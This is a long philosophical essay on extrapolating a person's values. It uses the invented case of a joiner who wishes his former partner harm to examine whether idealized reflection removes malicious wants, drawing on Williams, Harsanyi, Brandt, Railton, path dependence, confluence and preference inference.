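# Path dependence in extrapolating a person's values, and whether malicious wants survive

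## What it means to extrapolate a person's values, and why malice is a test

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what that person would want after learning more and thinking longer, and then treating the answer as a better guide than what the person wants today. Economists and philosophers developed the idea partly to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. Some AI researchers have since proposed it as a target for AI systems that act on people's behalf. But the same person might arrive at different values depending on which facts, experiences and reflection come first. Someone who wishes to harm another person may give up that wish or come to endorse it, depending on the order.

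Daniel is a joiner whose business partner, Victor, left three years ago and took the firm's two largest customers. Daniel wants Victor to suffer. He no longer cares about the customers, and an apology would not interest him. He would be pleased to hear that Victor had a painful illness, even if Victor never learned that anybody had wished it on him. Suppose Daniel has an AI that is meant to serve his "real" values rather than whatever he types on a bad evening. The AI needs a model of those values, and the model could treat his wish in three ways. It could include the wish as it stands, which would describe Daniel today. It could leave the wish out on the prediction, which might be false, that a better-informed Daniel would have dropped it. Or it could include the wish with an instruction never to act on it, which would be someone else's decision about Daniel.

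### Wants that rest on a mistake

The usual argument for looking past a person's present wants starts with an example from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, when it is actually petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. The man's belief explains why he drinks, and he acts rationally relative to that belief, but he only thinks he has a reason.

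Williams drew a two-part rule from the case. A want gives its owner no reason to act if the want depends on a false belief, or if the owner is wrong that the act would satisfy it. The petrol case fits either part, depending on how we describe the want. If the man wants to drink what is in this bottle, his want depends on the false belief that it is gin. If he wants gin, the want doesn't depend on that belief, but he is wrong that drinking from this bottle would satisfy it.

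The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, built a similar correction into utilitarian theory. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion, from the person's true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted this distinction because he held that only a person's own wants can settle what is good for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. But people do want things that are bad for them. If no outside standard may overrule them, the only way to explain the mistake is that what they now pursue conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

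Harsanyi gives a later example in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, but only medicine A would work. Ron has what Harsanyi by then called an informed preference for A. Hardly anyone would object if a doctor or an AI interpreted Ron's request as showing a preference for A.

### Correcting a means and changing an end

Ron and the gin drinker are easy cases because neither has to change his goal. Ron wants to get well both before and after the correction. The legal philosopher Donald Regan gives a similar case in *On Preferences and Promises* (1985), a reply to another of Harsanyi's essays. Jones wants to go to Chicago, but only to see his friend Brown, and he doesn't know that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Telling Jones about the move corrects his preference about means but doesn't change his wish to see Brown, which Regan calls an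 ultimate preference.

Correcting false beliefs may also remove some of Daniel's hatred. Suppose the two customers left because Daniel kept delivering late, and Victor had nothing to do with it. If Daniel wanted Victor to suffer only because he believed Victor had stolen the customers, the want depended on a false belief, and Williams's rule removes it. Now suppose Victor did exactly what Daniel thinks he did. Daniel then has every fact right and still wants Victor to be in pain, so anything that removes the want changes one of Daniel's ends.

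Williams did allow that thinking can remove a desire. A man may favour some development because he has not sufficiently imagined what it would be like, and may lose the desire once he has a more concrete sense of it. Imagination can also create new desires. A vivid picture of Victor in a hospital bed might end Daniel's wish or give it a detail it had lacked, and Williams's account does not determine which. He also said that his rule deals with wants based on false belief, and that "regrettable, imprudent, or deviant" wants raise different issues. So the petrol example, which writers often use to introduce idealized wants in general, does not by itself support the claim that idealization removes cruel ones.

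On Williams's view, sound deliberation includes knowing the facts but does not include being motivated toward prudence or morality. *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action* (2001) disputes his argument for this, so the point is not secure. But if we instead define sound deliberation to include moral motivation, malice disappears from the result because we put morality into the procedure, and we learn nothing about Daniel from its disappearance.

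Regan's objection was more basic. He asked why a theory that counts the satisfaction of preferences as the fundamental good should let facts and logic correct a person's ultimate preferences. The ultimate preferences a person actually has are his present ones, so it is unclear how he benefits from an event that frustrates them and satisfies only the preferences he would have had after correction. One answer is that people enjoy life more once they have shed preferences that came from error or misplaced guilt. Regan found two faults in this answer. Deliberation may replace a preference that a person can satisfy with one that he cannot. The answer also implicitly treats enjoyment as the real good, although philosophers moved to preference theories because enjoyment seemed inadequate. Regan still thought that deliberating about one's ends was desirable, even morally required, but he denied that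 a preference theory can explain why.

This is a bigger problem for Daniel than for Ron. An AI that swaps medicine B for medicine A gives Ron what he is after. But an AI that deletes the wish about Victor replaces something Daniel actually wants with what a hypothetical Daniel would want, and the change can't be explained as correcting a mistake.

People can also come to want for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Harsanyi called this transmutation and gave the example of an engineering student who takes up mathematics as a tool and comes to love it for itself. Hostility can presumably develop the same way. Daniel may have first wanted Victor's firm to fail so that the customers would come back, but three years later he has forgotten the customers and wants the failure for its own sake. Harsanyi also noted that people can dislike a stranger because his accent reminds them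 of a bad teacher, perhaps without ever realizing that this is the reason. Such a dislike need not involve any false belief about the stranger. Learning its origin might or might not end the dislike, and a theory of extrapolation has to specify whether the process includes that kind of learning.

### The terms, and what counts as malice

An *extrapolation procedure* is a rule that takes a person's present psychology and returns the values the person would hold after specified learning, experience and reflection. Harsanyi's definition of true preferences is a sketch of one, since it requires all the relevant facts and careful reasoning but doesn't specify the order in which the person learns the facts. An *endpoint* is the set of values at which the procedure stops, either because further steps change nothing or because the procedure has a set limit, such as a thousand hours of reading. The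 *ideal self* is the hypothetical improved version of a person whose wants a theory treats as authoritative for the actual person. The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed well-known theories of this type.

A *malicious want* is a want for another's suffering or loss for its own sake. Three neighbouring attitudes are easy to confuse with it.

Harm wanted as a means is the easiest kind to identify. If Daniel wanted Victor bankrupt only to win back the customers, he would lose interest in the bankruptcy as soon as the customers returned by some other route. Learning that another route exists can remove a want like this.

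Deserved punishment is a harder case, because its supporters do not want the suffering merely as a means either. They hold that a wrongdoer should suffer because of the wrong and in proportion to it. As they understand it, this want has conditions that malice lacks. It lapses if the accused turns out to be innocent, it limits how much suffering is wanted, and it would apply equally if Victor had cheated a stranger. If Daniel would still want Victor to suffer after Victor had paid everything back and served a sentence, his want is no longer for deserved punishment. Some readers will think retribution is a form of malice. They may be right, but a model of Daniel's values should not assume it, since Daniel might believe in retribution and be ashamed of malice. Behavioural economists draw a similar line. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short piece on experimental games, describes antisocial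 preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even when one loses by it, and separates them from the punishment of people who break social norms. Accepting a loss is useful evidence because it makes material gain a poor explanation, but it does not separate spite from punishment, since people may also accept a loss to punish.

Indifference is the absence of a want. A competitor who undercuts Victor and does not care whether Victor's firm survives would accept the same profit with Victor unharmed. Daniel would choose the outcome in which Victor suffers, if the profit were the same either way. Indifference and malice can do equal damage, but reforming them requires different changes. Reflection has to create a concern for Victor that the competitor lacks. Daniel already cares how Victor fares, so reflection would have to remove or reverse that concern.

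### Keeping malice out by rule

Harsanyi thought some antisocial preferences could survive better information. He wrote that they "may very well be" true preferences under his own definition, so he excluded them outright, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The legal scholar Howard Chang discusses antisocial preferences under the heading "laundering preferences" in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). The phrase describes the procedure well enough, since some preferences are removed before the rest are added up.

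His reason is that utilitarian morality is based on general goodwill and human sympathy, and no amount of goodwill toward one person can oblige anybody to help that person hurt someone else out of sadism, ill will or malice. Someone with such feelings stays in the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because the hostile part is not counted.

This is a good argument that nobody owes Daniel help in hurting Victor, but it doesn't show that Daniel does not want Victor hurt, and Harsanyi did not claim that it did. He excluded malice from *social* utility, the total that a society should promote, but kept the principle that Daniel's own preferences determine what is good for Daniel. An AI built on this pattern could keep the wish in its model of Daniel and give it no weight in deciding what to do. Deleting the wish from the model would need a further reason.

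The main objection to the rule is that Harsanyi excluded "clearly antisocial" preferences without giving a test for them. His list includes resentment, yet Daniel's resentment may include an accurate judgment that Victor cheated him, and a rule that excludes the resentment also excludes that judgment. Harsanyi knew that a test was missing. In a note, he credited the German philosopher Leonard Nelson with a more general distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, regretted that Nelson had offered no clear formal criterion for it, and left the problem for another occasion. Until someone supplies a criterion, whoever writes the rule must use their own moral judgment to decide which preferences to exclude.

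In the later paper, Harsanyi went further and excluded all external preferences from social utility. External preferences are, roughly, preferences about how other people's lives go rather than one's own. This rule takes less judgment to apply, since nobody has to decide whether a given hostility is malice or justice. But it excludes Daniel's hope that the children in the next town get a decent school along with his hope that Victor falls ill.

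Other utilitarians reject the exclusion, and Harsanyi cites J. J. C. Smart as an example. A utilitarian who counts every satisfaction can point out that Victor's pain already counts against Daniel's pleasure and will normally outweigh it. The exclusion then matters mostly when the pleasure outweighs the pain, as when a large crowd would enjoy one man's suffering, and most people would want the exclusion in that case.

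Still, a rule has two practical merits. Anyone can read it and object to it, and it gives the same result no matter what Daniel learns first.

### Trusting reflection to remove it

The other approach is to improve the person's information and thinking, without any rule against malice, and expect the malicious want to disappear. Its appeal is that Daniel himself would have given up his wish, or would do so under better conditions, so an AI that ignored the wish would be following him rather than overruling him.

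The best-known proposal for an AI guided by idealized wants is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. Under CEV, an AI would act on the wishes that humans would have in common if they knew more, thought faster and had grown further together.

Whether reflection reliably removes malice depends partly on facts about people, and Harsanyi's own theory gives some reason to doubt that it does. Harsanyi observed that correct information is the same for everyone, so any remaining differences between people's informed preferences must come from their innate drives, life experiences and social influences. He thought the differences in experience and influence could be quite large. So two people who agree on every fact about Victor may still disagree about whether to welcome his pain. A defender of reflection can answer that facts were never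 supposed to be enough, and that the procedure should also supply new experiences, such as long acquaintance with the person one hates. The procedure then needs a rule for which experiences to supply, and when. If Daniel spent his first year of reflection with Victor's family, he might end up with different values than if he spent it among other people Victor cheated.

So although some respectable course of reflection probably ends with Daniel forgiving Victor, that isn't enough to justify leaving out the want. If every reasonable extrapolation of Daniel's values would remove it, an AI can leave it out and truthfully say that it is following Daniel. If only some would, whoever picks the procedure also decides whether Victor's suffering counts among the things Daniel values.

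## Underdetermination and path dependence defined

To check whether every reasonable extrapolation would remove Daniel's wish, we need a more exact model of extrapolation. In a simple model, Daniel is in some *state of values*, written v, at any moment. The state includes what he wants and how strongly, as well as what he believes, what he pays attention to and whom he is willing to hear out. A *step* is one thing the procedure puts him through, such as reading a document, meeting somebody or taking a quiet week to think. Each step takes him from one state to another, so we can write it as a function. If f stands for reading Victor's letters, f(v) is the state Daniel is in afterwards.

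Two steps f and g *commute* at v if f(g(v)) = g(f(v)), meaning that Daniel reaches the same state whichever step he takes first. Adding 3 to a number commutes with adding 5 but not with doubling, since 1 becomes 8 if we add first and 5 if we double first. If every pair of steps commutes at every state Daniel might pass through, reordering the steps can't change where he ends up, because we can turn any order into any other by swapping neighbouring steps one pair at a time. The order may also make no difference to where he ends up when two steps don't commute, because a later step may erase the difference between them.

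An extrapolation is *path-dependent* if its endpoint depends on the order of its inputs. Many writers use the term more loosely, to mean only that history matters. In *Path Dependence*, an essay on how political and economic institutions develop, Page (2006) objected that this loose use had deprived the term of its analytic value. He coined the anagram "phat dependence" for processes whose outcome depends on which events have happened but not on their order.

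His main example is an urn with one maroon and one brown ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps going. The urn may settle at 80 per cent maroon, 63 per cent, or any other proportion, so early luck has lasting effects. But three maroon draws followed by one brown leave the same urn as one brown followed by three maroon. Similarly, the endpoint of Daniel's reflection might depend on how many of Victor's friends he met, and how many of the other people Victor had cheated, but not on the order in which he met them. A designer would then have to justify the choice of people Daniel meets. If the reflection is path-dependent, the designer also has to justify the order.

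Page also separated temporary effects of history from lasting ones. If the person at the urn adds a ball of the *opposite* colour after each draw, past draws still affect the next one, but the proportions always drift back to half and half. Similarly, what Daniel reads in February may affect his mood in March without affecting where he ends up. The effect on his mood would matter only if the procedure stopped in March.

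### A constructed example

Let h be the strength of Daniel's hostility toward Victor, starting at 0.5, with no upper limit. This is a made-up example, and the numbers come from no experiment. Daniel's extrapolation has three steps:

- **E:** Daniel meets Victor's family. This halves h if h is below 0.6. Otherwise it does nothing, because a Daniel that hostile sits through the visit without taking anything in.
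- **B:** Daniel reads the full record of the betrayal. This adds 0.3 to h.
- **Review:** Daniel asks himself whether he stands by his hatred. He endorses it if h is at least 0.6 and drops it otherwise, and the procedure stops.

| Order of steps | h after each step before the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E, B, review | 0.25, 0.55 | dropped |
| B, E, review | 0.8, 0.8 | endorsed |
| Review first | (still 0.5) | dropped |
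| E, B, E again, review | 0.25, 0.55, 0.275 | dropped |
| B, E, E again, review | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | endorsed |

In the top two rows, Daniel starts out the same, meets the same people and reads the same pages, but he forgives Victor in one and stands by his hatred in the other. If he holds the review first, he drops the hatred without having learned anything.

Sending Daniel back to the family at the end, so that their company is fresh in his mind on either path, does not remove the difference between the paths. The last two rows show that the second visit softens the Daniel who had already softened and leaves the other unchanged, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.525. A second reading of the record would bring both to the same verdict, but that verdict would be endorsement, at 0.85 on one path and 1.1 on the other. It would also count the same evidence twice.

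The order of the steps decides whether Daniel keeps his hatred because step E has a threshold, and reading the record first makes him unwilling to listen to the family. If the visit instead halved his hostility however strong it was, E followed by B would still give 0.55, and B followed by E would give 0.4. The steps would still not commute, but Daniel would drop the hatred either way.

Order also matters only for some starting points. If Daniel starts below 0.3, he drops the hatred whether he begins with the family or the record. If he starts at 0.6 or above, he endorses it in either order. The outcome depends on the order only if he starts between 0.3 and 0.6. So the same procedure can be path-dependent for Daniel but not for his brother, who is only mildly annoyed.

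Path dependence is different from sensitivity to initial conditions, the idea from chaos theory that a tiny difference at the start can grow into a large one. Page lists confusing the two as a common mistake in this area. The example contains both. If Daniel meets the family first, starting at 0.59 takes him to 0.595 and he drops his hatred, while starting at 0.61 takes him to 0.91 and he endorses it. Better measurement would tell us where Daniel starts, but not whether, if he starts at exactly 0.5, he should meet the family before he reads the record.

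### Whether parted paths can meet again

The example lacks a property that computer scientists who study step-by-step rewriting call *confluence*. A process is confluent if, whenever two paths lead from the same state to different states, further steps can bring both to a common state. Ordinary arithmetic is confluent. In (3 + 4) × (2 + 6), we can work out either bracket first and get 56.

A confluent process has at most one endpoint from a given start. If it had two, confluence would require some state that both lead to, but no steps lead out of an endpoint, so the two must be the same. There may be no endpoint at all, because a confluent process may never end.

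Checking confluence directly would mean comparing every possible path with every other. Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes this unnecessary when every path eventually ends. In that case, if any two paths that split at a single step can meet again after further steps, then all paths from the same start reach the same endpoint.

The proof works backwards from the endpoints. If two paths leave the same state, one through a and the other through b, then by assumption a and b can both lead to some common state c. Two paths therefore leave a: one continues the original path, and the other leads to c. Since a is closer to the end than the starting state, these two paths can meet if the lemma already holds for states closer to the end. The same reasoning at b shows that the other original path can meet them too. Because every path ends, this reasoning eventually reaches the endpoints,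 where the lemma holds because no further steps are possible.

The result fails without the condition that every path ends. Suppose Daniel can keep swinging between a forgiving mood and a vengeful one. From the forgiving mood he can forgive Victor for good, and from the vengeful mood he can commit himself to hatred for good. Every one-step split can be repaired. If he swings to vengefulness when he could have forgiven, he can swing back and forgive, and the same is true in the other direction. Yet the two endpoints can never be reconciled, because Daniel can no longer reconsider once he reaches either one.

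In the hostility example, every path ends because Daniel uses each input once and then holds the review. But the paths that split at the first step never rejoin. Daniel drops the hatred if he meets the family first and endorses it if he reads the record first, however he finishes.

The lemma could save a designer a great deal of work, because ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders but form only 45 pairs. The designer would still have to check each pair at every state in which Daniel might encounter it, and know what each step does to him there.

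A person's reflection might never end. Page points to a theorem about processes that move among finitely many states with fixed probabilities. If such a process can eventually get from any state to any other, the share of time it spends in each state settles to the same long-run value wherever it began. So if Daniel could always return from forgiveness to hatred and back again, the early order of his experiences would eventually stop mattering. But he would also have no endpoint, so a designer who wanted a single answer would have to stop him at some moment and take whatever he wanted then.

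### When order cannot matter

Bayesian updating never produces path dependence. In each update, a person multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well the new evidence fits it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the order of the evidence makes none either. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, gives a general proof and illustrates it with a survey of birds. The surveyors begin by thinking that 25 per cent of the birds in an area are robins. One year's count raises this to about 39 per cent, and the next year's lowers it to about 34. Had the counts come in the opposite order, the estimate would have been about 23 per cent after one year, but still about 34 after two.

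To get from beliefs to wants, suppose that Daniel's ultimate ends are fixed and represented by U, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good he finds it. He ranks his options by expected value, which he calculates for each option by multiplying the probability of every outcome, given what he has learned, by its U and adding up the results. Learning the same facts in a different order changes neither the probabilities nor U, so his ranking stays the same. Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine for his pneumonia, also has fixed ends, so he will want medicine A whether he reads about A or B first.

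This is reassuring for Ron, but not for anyone who hopes that learning will rid Daniel of his wish for Victor to suffer. Daniel wants this *for its own sake*, so the wish is part of U and survives whatever order the steps are taken in, unless the procedure includes a step that changes ends. If it includes such steps, their order may affect the result.

Path dependence therefore needs steps other than ordinary conditioning. Some steps change a person's ends directly, as when Daniel spends a year with Victor's children and comes to care about them. Others change what he pays attention to. If Daniel has just read the record, he may look for further betrayals and never ask about Victor's illness, so he ends up with different facts. Still others change his willingness to listen, as in the constructed example.

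Beliefs alone can also depend on order if a person updates by a poor rule. Suppose Daniel thinks it 40 per cent likely that Victor planned the theft of the customers for months. One witness puts the probability at 80 per cent and another at 20, and Daniel averages his estimate with each opinion as he hears it. If he hears the 80 first he finishes at 40 per cent, and if he hears the 20 first he finishes at 55. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, treat this dependence on order as a defect, since the person has the same total information either way. They study Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for learning that makes something more or less likely without making it certain. They show that, given some neutral assumptions, order is irrelevant under that rule only if the person merges opinions by multiplying the probabilities and rescaling. Daniel would then finish at 40 per cent in either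 order.

So a designer can remove this form of path dependence by choosing a better rule for beliefs. What would count as a better rule for ends is much less clear. Two people with the same information should perhaps agree about whether Victor planned the theft, but few would say that a friendship and a betrayal must have the same combined effect on someone whichever came first.

People are not ideal Bayesians, as laboratory work on order effects suggests. Jacobs gives the example of two sentences, "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". Bob seems kind when they are read in that order, but if the order is reversed, readers may wonder what he did to her.

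In an online discussion of AI, one contributor separated "regular" from "chaotic" reflection along similar lines. Regular reflection resolves uncertainty about values much as Bayesian inference resolves uncertainty about facts, so it converges and doesn't depend on the path. Chaotic reflection occurs when an agent has picked up many rules, including rules about rules, finds them unsatisfactory and tries to make them coherent. The result varies with the order in which the agent applies the rules. Daniel might hold both "distrust what I conclude when angry" and "distrust anyone who gains from my calming down". If Victor's sister asks Daniel to calm down, whichever rule he applies first may lead him to discard the other.

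The contributor added that even an agent that eventually reflects in the regular way will have started with chaotic steps. This is an informal comment with no proof or data behind it, but it is plausible for human beings. Confluence guarantees a single endpoint only for a given starting point. If Daniel's early, disorderly reflection could leave him in either of two states, orderly reflection after that may take each version of him to a different endpoint. Someone replied by asking why the place an agent reaches after a chaotic path, or even the place where it began, should carry any authority, which is a question that theorems about convergence don't answer.

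### Several endpoints without path dependence

*Underdetermination* is the broader problem. A person's endpoint is underdetermined if his present psychology and the stated standards for a good extrapolation together allow more than one endpoint. Different orders are only one source of this.

Two procedures might differ only in when they stop. The stated standard is that Daniel should talk at length with people who know Victor well. In this variant, which is also constructed, each conversation lowers h by 0.02 until h reaches zero, regardless of who the other person is or when they talk, so the steps commute. One procedure stops after ten conversations, which lower h from 0.5 to 0.3. The other continues until further conversations change nothing, which happens after twenty-five, when h is zero. Both procedures meet the standard and neither is path-dependent, but the first leaves Daniel with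 some ill will toward Victor and the second leaves him with none.

Path dependence can also occur without underdetermination. Suppose the standard required a person to learn about events in the order they happened. Daniel's steps might still fail to commute, so that a different order would have led him to a different endpoint, but the standard would permit only one order, so the endpoint would be unique. Path dependence produces underdetermination only when the standards leave the order open. A designer can always remove the underdetermination by adding requirements, but each new requirement needs its own justification. Even chronological order, which sounds neutral, needs one, because it puts ten good years of partnership before the betrayal in Daniel's case.

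### Three classes of want

An *admissible procedure* is one that meets the stated standards and that the person's present attitudes do not rule out. Writing P(v) for the values that procedure P returns when it starts from v, we can sort any want into one of three classes:

- A want is **robust** if it is in P(v) for every admissible P.
- It is **robustly dropped** if it is in P(v) for no admissible P.
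- It is **procedure-dependent** if it is in P(v) for some admissible P and not for others.

Ron's wish to recover is presumably robust. If Daniel hates Victor only because he wrongly believes that Victor took the customers, the hatred is robustly dropped, provided that he learns the truth under every admissible procedure. In the hostility example, Daniel's wish does not depend on any false belief, and it is procedure-dependent as long as both E-then-B and B-then-E are admissible.

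Daniel's present attitudes can change that. Suppose he says today, "Don't let me read that file before I've met his family; I know what I'm like." If we take this as ruling out B-then-E, he drops the hatred in every remaining order in which he holds the review last, and the wish counts as robustly dropped. This result depends on what Daniel said about his own reflection and requires no judgment from anyone else about whether hatred is bad.

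Which class a want falls into depends on which procedures count as admissible. Adding procedures can turn a robust want into a procedure-dependent one, but never the reverse. A designer who admits many ways of reflecting will therefore find fewer robust wants in Daniel than a stricter designer would, even if both know the same facts about him.

The definition is also strict, since a want is procedure-dependent even if 999 admissible procedures remove it and only one keeps it. Readers who prefer to go by the majority would need a way to tell procedures apart and weight them, including a rule for whether the ten-conversation and eleven-conversation procedures count as one or two. The three classes don't come in degrees, unlike Yudkowsky's "spread", which is the degree to which a person's extrapolated volition is unpredictable or has several probable outcomes.

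### Not knowing what Daniel values now

So far we have assumed that Daniel's present state v is known exactly. In practice an AI would have to infer it, and several states could fit the evidence. That uncertainty is a separate problem from underdetermination, where extrapolation can have several endpoints even if we know v perfectly.

Inferring a person's values from their behaviour is already difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; NeurIPS 2018) studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches what people do and infers what they want. The paper describes a person by two unknowns. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The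 AI observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour in question. So when Daniel warns customers away from Victor, he may want Victor ruined and be acting rationally, or he may want Victor to prosper and be choosing the worst possible way to achieve it. More observation doesn't help, because the result already assumes that the AI can predict everything Daniel would do. The ambiguity also matters in practice, because whatever the AI then does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

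Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out a perfectly inverted Daniel, even though a sane one seems simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. By that measure the two explanations are about equal, because a program needs only a couple of extra minus signs to turn the sensible pair (p, R) into the inverted pair (−p, −R). Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a Daniel who wants nothing and just behaves as he does.

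These claims about simplicity are less secure than the basic result. They assume a "reasonable" programming language, though nobody has fully defined "reasonable", and the claim that sensible explanations are *more* complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. An AI would need some of these too.

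Even if it has them and concludes that Daniel's hostility is 0.5, the order of E and B still decides whether he forgives Victor. Conversely, if the only question is whether the hatred survives the three-step procedure, an AI doesn't need to find out whether h is 0.1 or 0.25, because Daniel drops the hatred from either starting point in any order. Knowing more about Daniel helps only when the possible starting points lead to different results.

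Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that an AI could avoid the inference by asking Daniel what he values and which of his actions he regards as mistakes. They cite survey research in which people's assessments of their own values shifted with something as trivial as the order of the questions. An AI that interviews Daniel to establish his starting point may therefore already be moving him along one path rather than another.

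## Why full information does not single out one ideal self

If the order of Daniel's reading and visits can determine whether he forgives Victor, one remedy is to have him learn everything. Nobody would then need to choose which facts he gets, and the order might not matter, since he would end up with all of them. Philosophers' full-information theories take this approach. They define what is good for a person, or what he rationally wants, as what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts and had properly taken them in.

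### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

Richard Brandt presented his version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought that philosophers could replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" without losing anything important, and that psychology could tell us which desires are rational. He called his test cognitive psychotherapy, although it doesn't need a therapist. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and sees which desires remain. Brandt counted a desire as irrational if it could not survive this process, and as rational otherwise.

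Brandt tried to keep all other influences out. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that nobody may sway the person with prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments, or put him into a relaxed state first, because these could bring in somebody else's values. Daniel would go over what Victor did, how Victor lives now and the consequences of revenge, but nobody could tell him that hatred is ugly.

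Peter Railton's theory has an adviser in place of Brandt's patient. The adviser is the person himself, fully informed, advising the person as he actually is. Loeb (1995) compares the two theories and quotes Railton's definition, which is roughly that a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

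That difference could matter to Daniel. Suppose full information would end his hatred, so the hatred is irrational by Brandt's test. Under Railton's definition, we must still ask what the informed Daniel would want for the present Daniel. He might want the present Daniel to drop the grudge at once. Or he might think the grudge is all that gets the present Daniel out of bed at the moment, and want him to keep it for another year.

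Loeb traces the appeal of both theories to two intuitions: that a person's good must be able to motivate that person, and that someone who knows more is better placed to judge what that good is. He argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both intuitions. They could conflict because each fact we give the adviser improves his claim to know better but may also make him less like the man he is advising.

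### What the therapy would do to hatred

Brandt expected his therapy to remove desires that a person had acquired through some kind of mistake. He described four types: those that depend on false beliefs, those that a culture instils artificially, those that generalize from untypical cases, and those that early deprivation has exaggerated. His explanation came from the psychology of conditioning. An adult who fears all dogs because one bit him as a child can keep reminding himself how the dogs he meets differ from that one, and the fear should fade.

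Some hatred fits this pattern. Loeb discusses a wish to see a man hanged that is based on a mistake, and learning the facts would presumably end it. Harsanyi describes a stranger whose accent reminds people of a bad teacher, and someone who keeps noticing that the stranger is not the teacher may stop disliking him. If Daniel's father also cheated people, and some of Daniel's anger at Victor comes from that, the therapy might remove that part of the anger.

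But the method could easily remove too much. Brandt saw that if a desire is irrational whenever such reminders could conceivably weaken it, then almost every learned desire is irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated exposure would actually diminish it. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that this draws no real distinction, because what "would actually" happen in a therapy that nobody undergoes is still hypothetical. This objection probably goes too far, since we often have good evidence that one hypothetical outcome is more likely than another. But it does show that, on Brandt's theory, whether Daniel's hatred is rational depends on a prediction about how he would respond to repeated exposure.

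If Daniel is right about Victor and isn't blaming him for what anyone else did, the therapy has no mistake to correct, and going over the betrayal in vivid detail might even renew his anger. If the hatred survives, it is rational by Brandt's definition. Brandt accepted a similar result for desires learned so firmly in early life that nothing can extinguish them. Sennett thinks this was a serious mistake. An alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends would have a rational desire to drink, as long as the facts didn't weaken his craving.

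Brandt's "rational" means only that having the desire is not irrational, so Daniel would make no error by losing his hatred. Sennett suggests three categories instead, in which facts weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and do not affect non-rational ones. Daniel's hatred might then be non-rational, which sounds less like approval, but he would hate Victor just as much.

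*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on the theory, distinguishes two ways to read the test. On the "democratic" reading, surviving the therapy makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survived. On the "elite" reading, the therapy helps people recognize desires that are rational on independent grounds. The elite reading could condemn hatred, but only if we already had those grounds, and Brandt was trying to do without them. The chapter also disputes his claim that people who had been through the therapy would choose to live under utilitarian rules. It argues that their choice depends mainly on benevolence they have independently of the therapy. If so, Daniel may finish the therapy with about as much goodwill toward Victor as he had before it.

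### The claim that there is one answer

So Brandt's therapy might leave Daniel's hatred in place. That would at least be a definite answer, and an AI could record it. But it would be definite only if three things were true:

1. There is a complete body of information relevant to Daniel's choices.
2. Daniel can take all of it in.
3. Once he has done so, he holds one set of wants, however he took it in.

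Brandt discussed a professor who would be better off leaving Harvard if he weren't appalled by the thought of detaching himself from it. Brandt thought that the professor's practical problem would be solved if he found that his reason for staying was irrational. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objected that if we give "good" a new meaning and let it guide our lives as before, we change our minds about how to live, not just our vocabulary. A simpler difficulty is that if one admissible course of therapy would cure the professor's attachment and another would strengthen it, learning this wouldn't tell him whether to leave.

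### What counts as all the information

Brandt required only available information. Rosati (1995) describes the move to full information as a natural development of Brandt's position, in response to fairly obvious objections. Loeb gives one reason for the move, which is that restricting the facts to the science of a person's day makes what is good for them depend implausibly on when they live. A Londoner who drank from a contaminated well before anyone understood cholera would then have been pursuing his own good.

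"Full" information has to mean all the relevant facts, and relevance may depend on the state the person is in. The history of Victor's illness is relevant to a Daniel who has begun to pity him, but may be irrelevant to a Daniel who hasn't. If we define a relevant fact as one that would affect what Daniel wants, the list of relevant facts can change with each thing he learns, and two orders of learning could produce two different lists. A designer can avoid this by including every fact, but then Daniel has to know everything about the universe to decide how he feels about his former partner.

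Even a complete list of facts would leave open how Daniel should encounter them. Velleman argues that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how it is represented. Daniel could read in a medical report that Victor is in constant pain, see it in a photograph, hear it from Victor's daughter or imagine it from the inside. The photograph might satisfy him, while the daughter's account might make him ashamed. Brandt's requirement that the representation be "ideally vivid" does not settle which of the two Daniel should encounter, since both are vivid.

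A defender could have Daniel encounter the fact in every form, but someone must still decide how often he encounters each form and in what order. Brandt's therapy relies on repetition, so a hundred photographs and one conversation would be a different treatment from the reverse.

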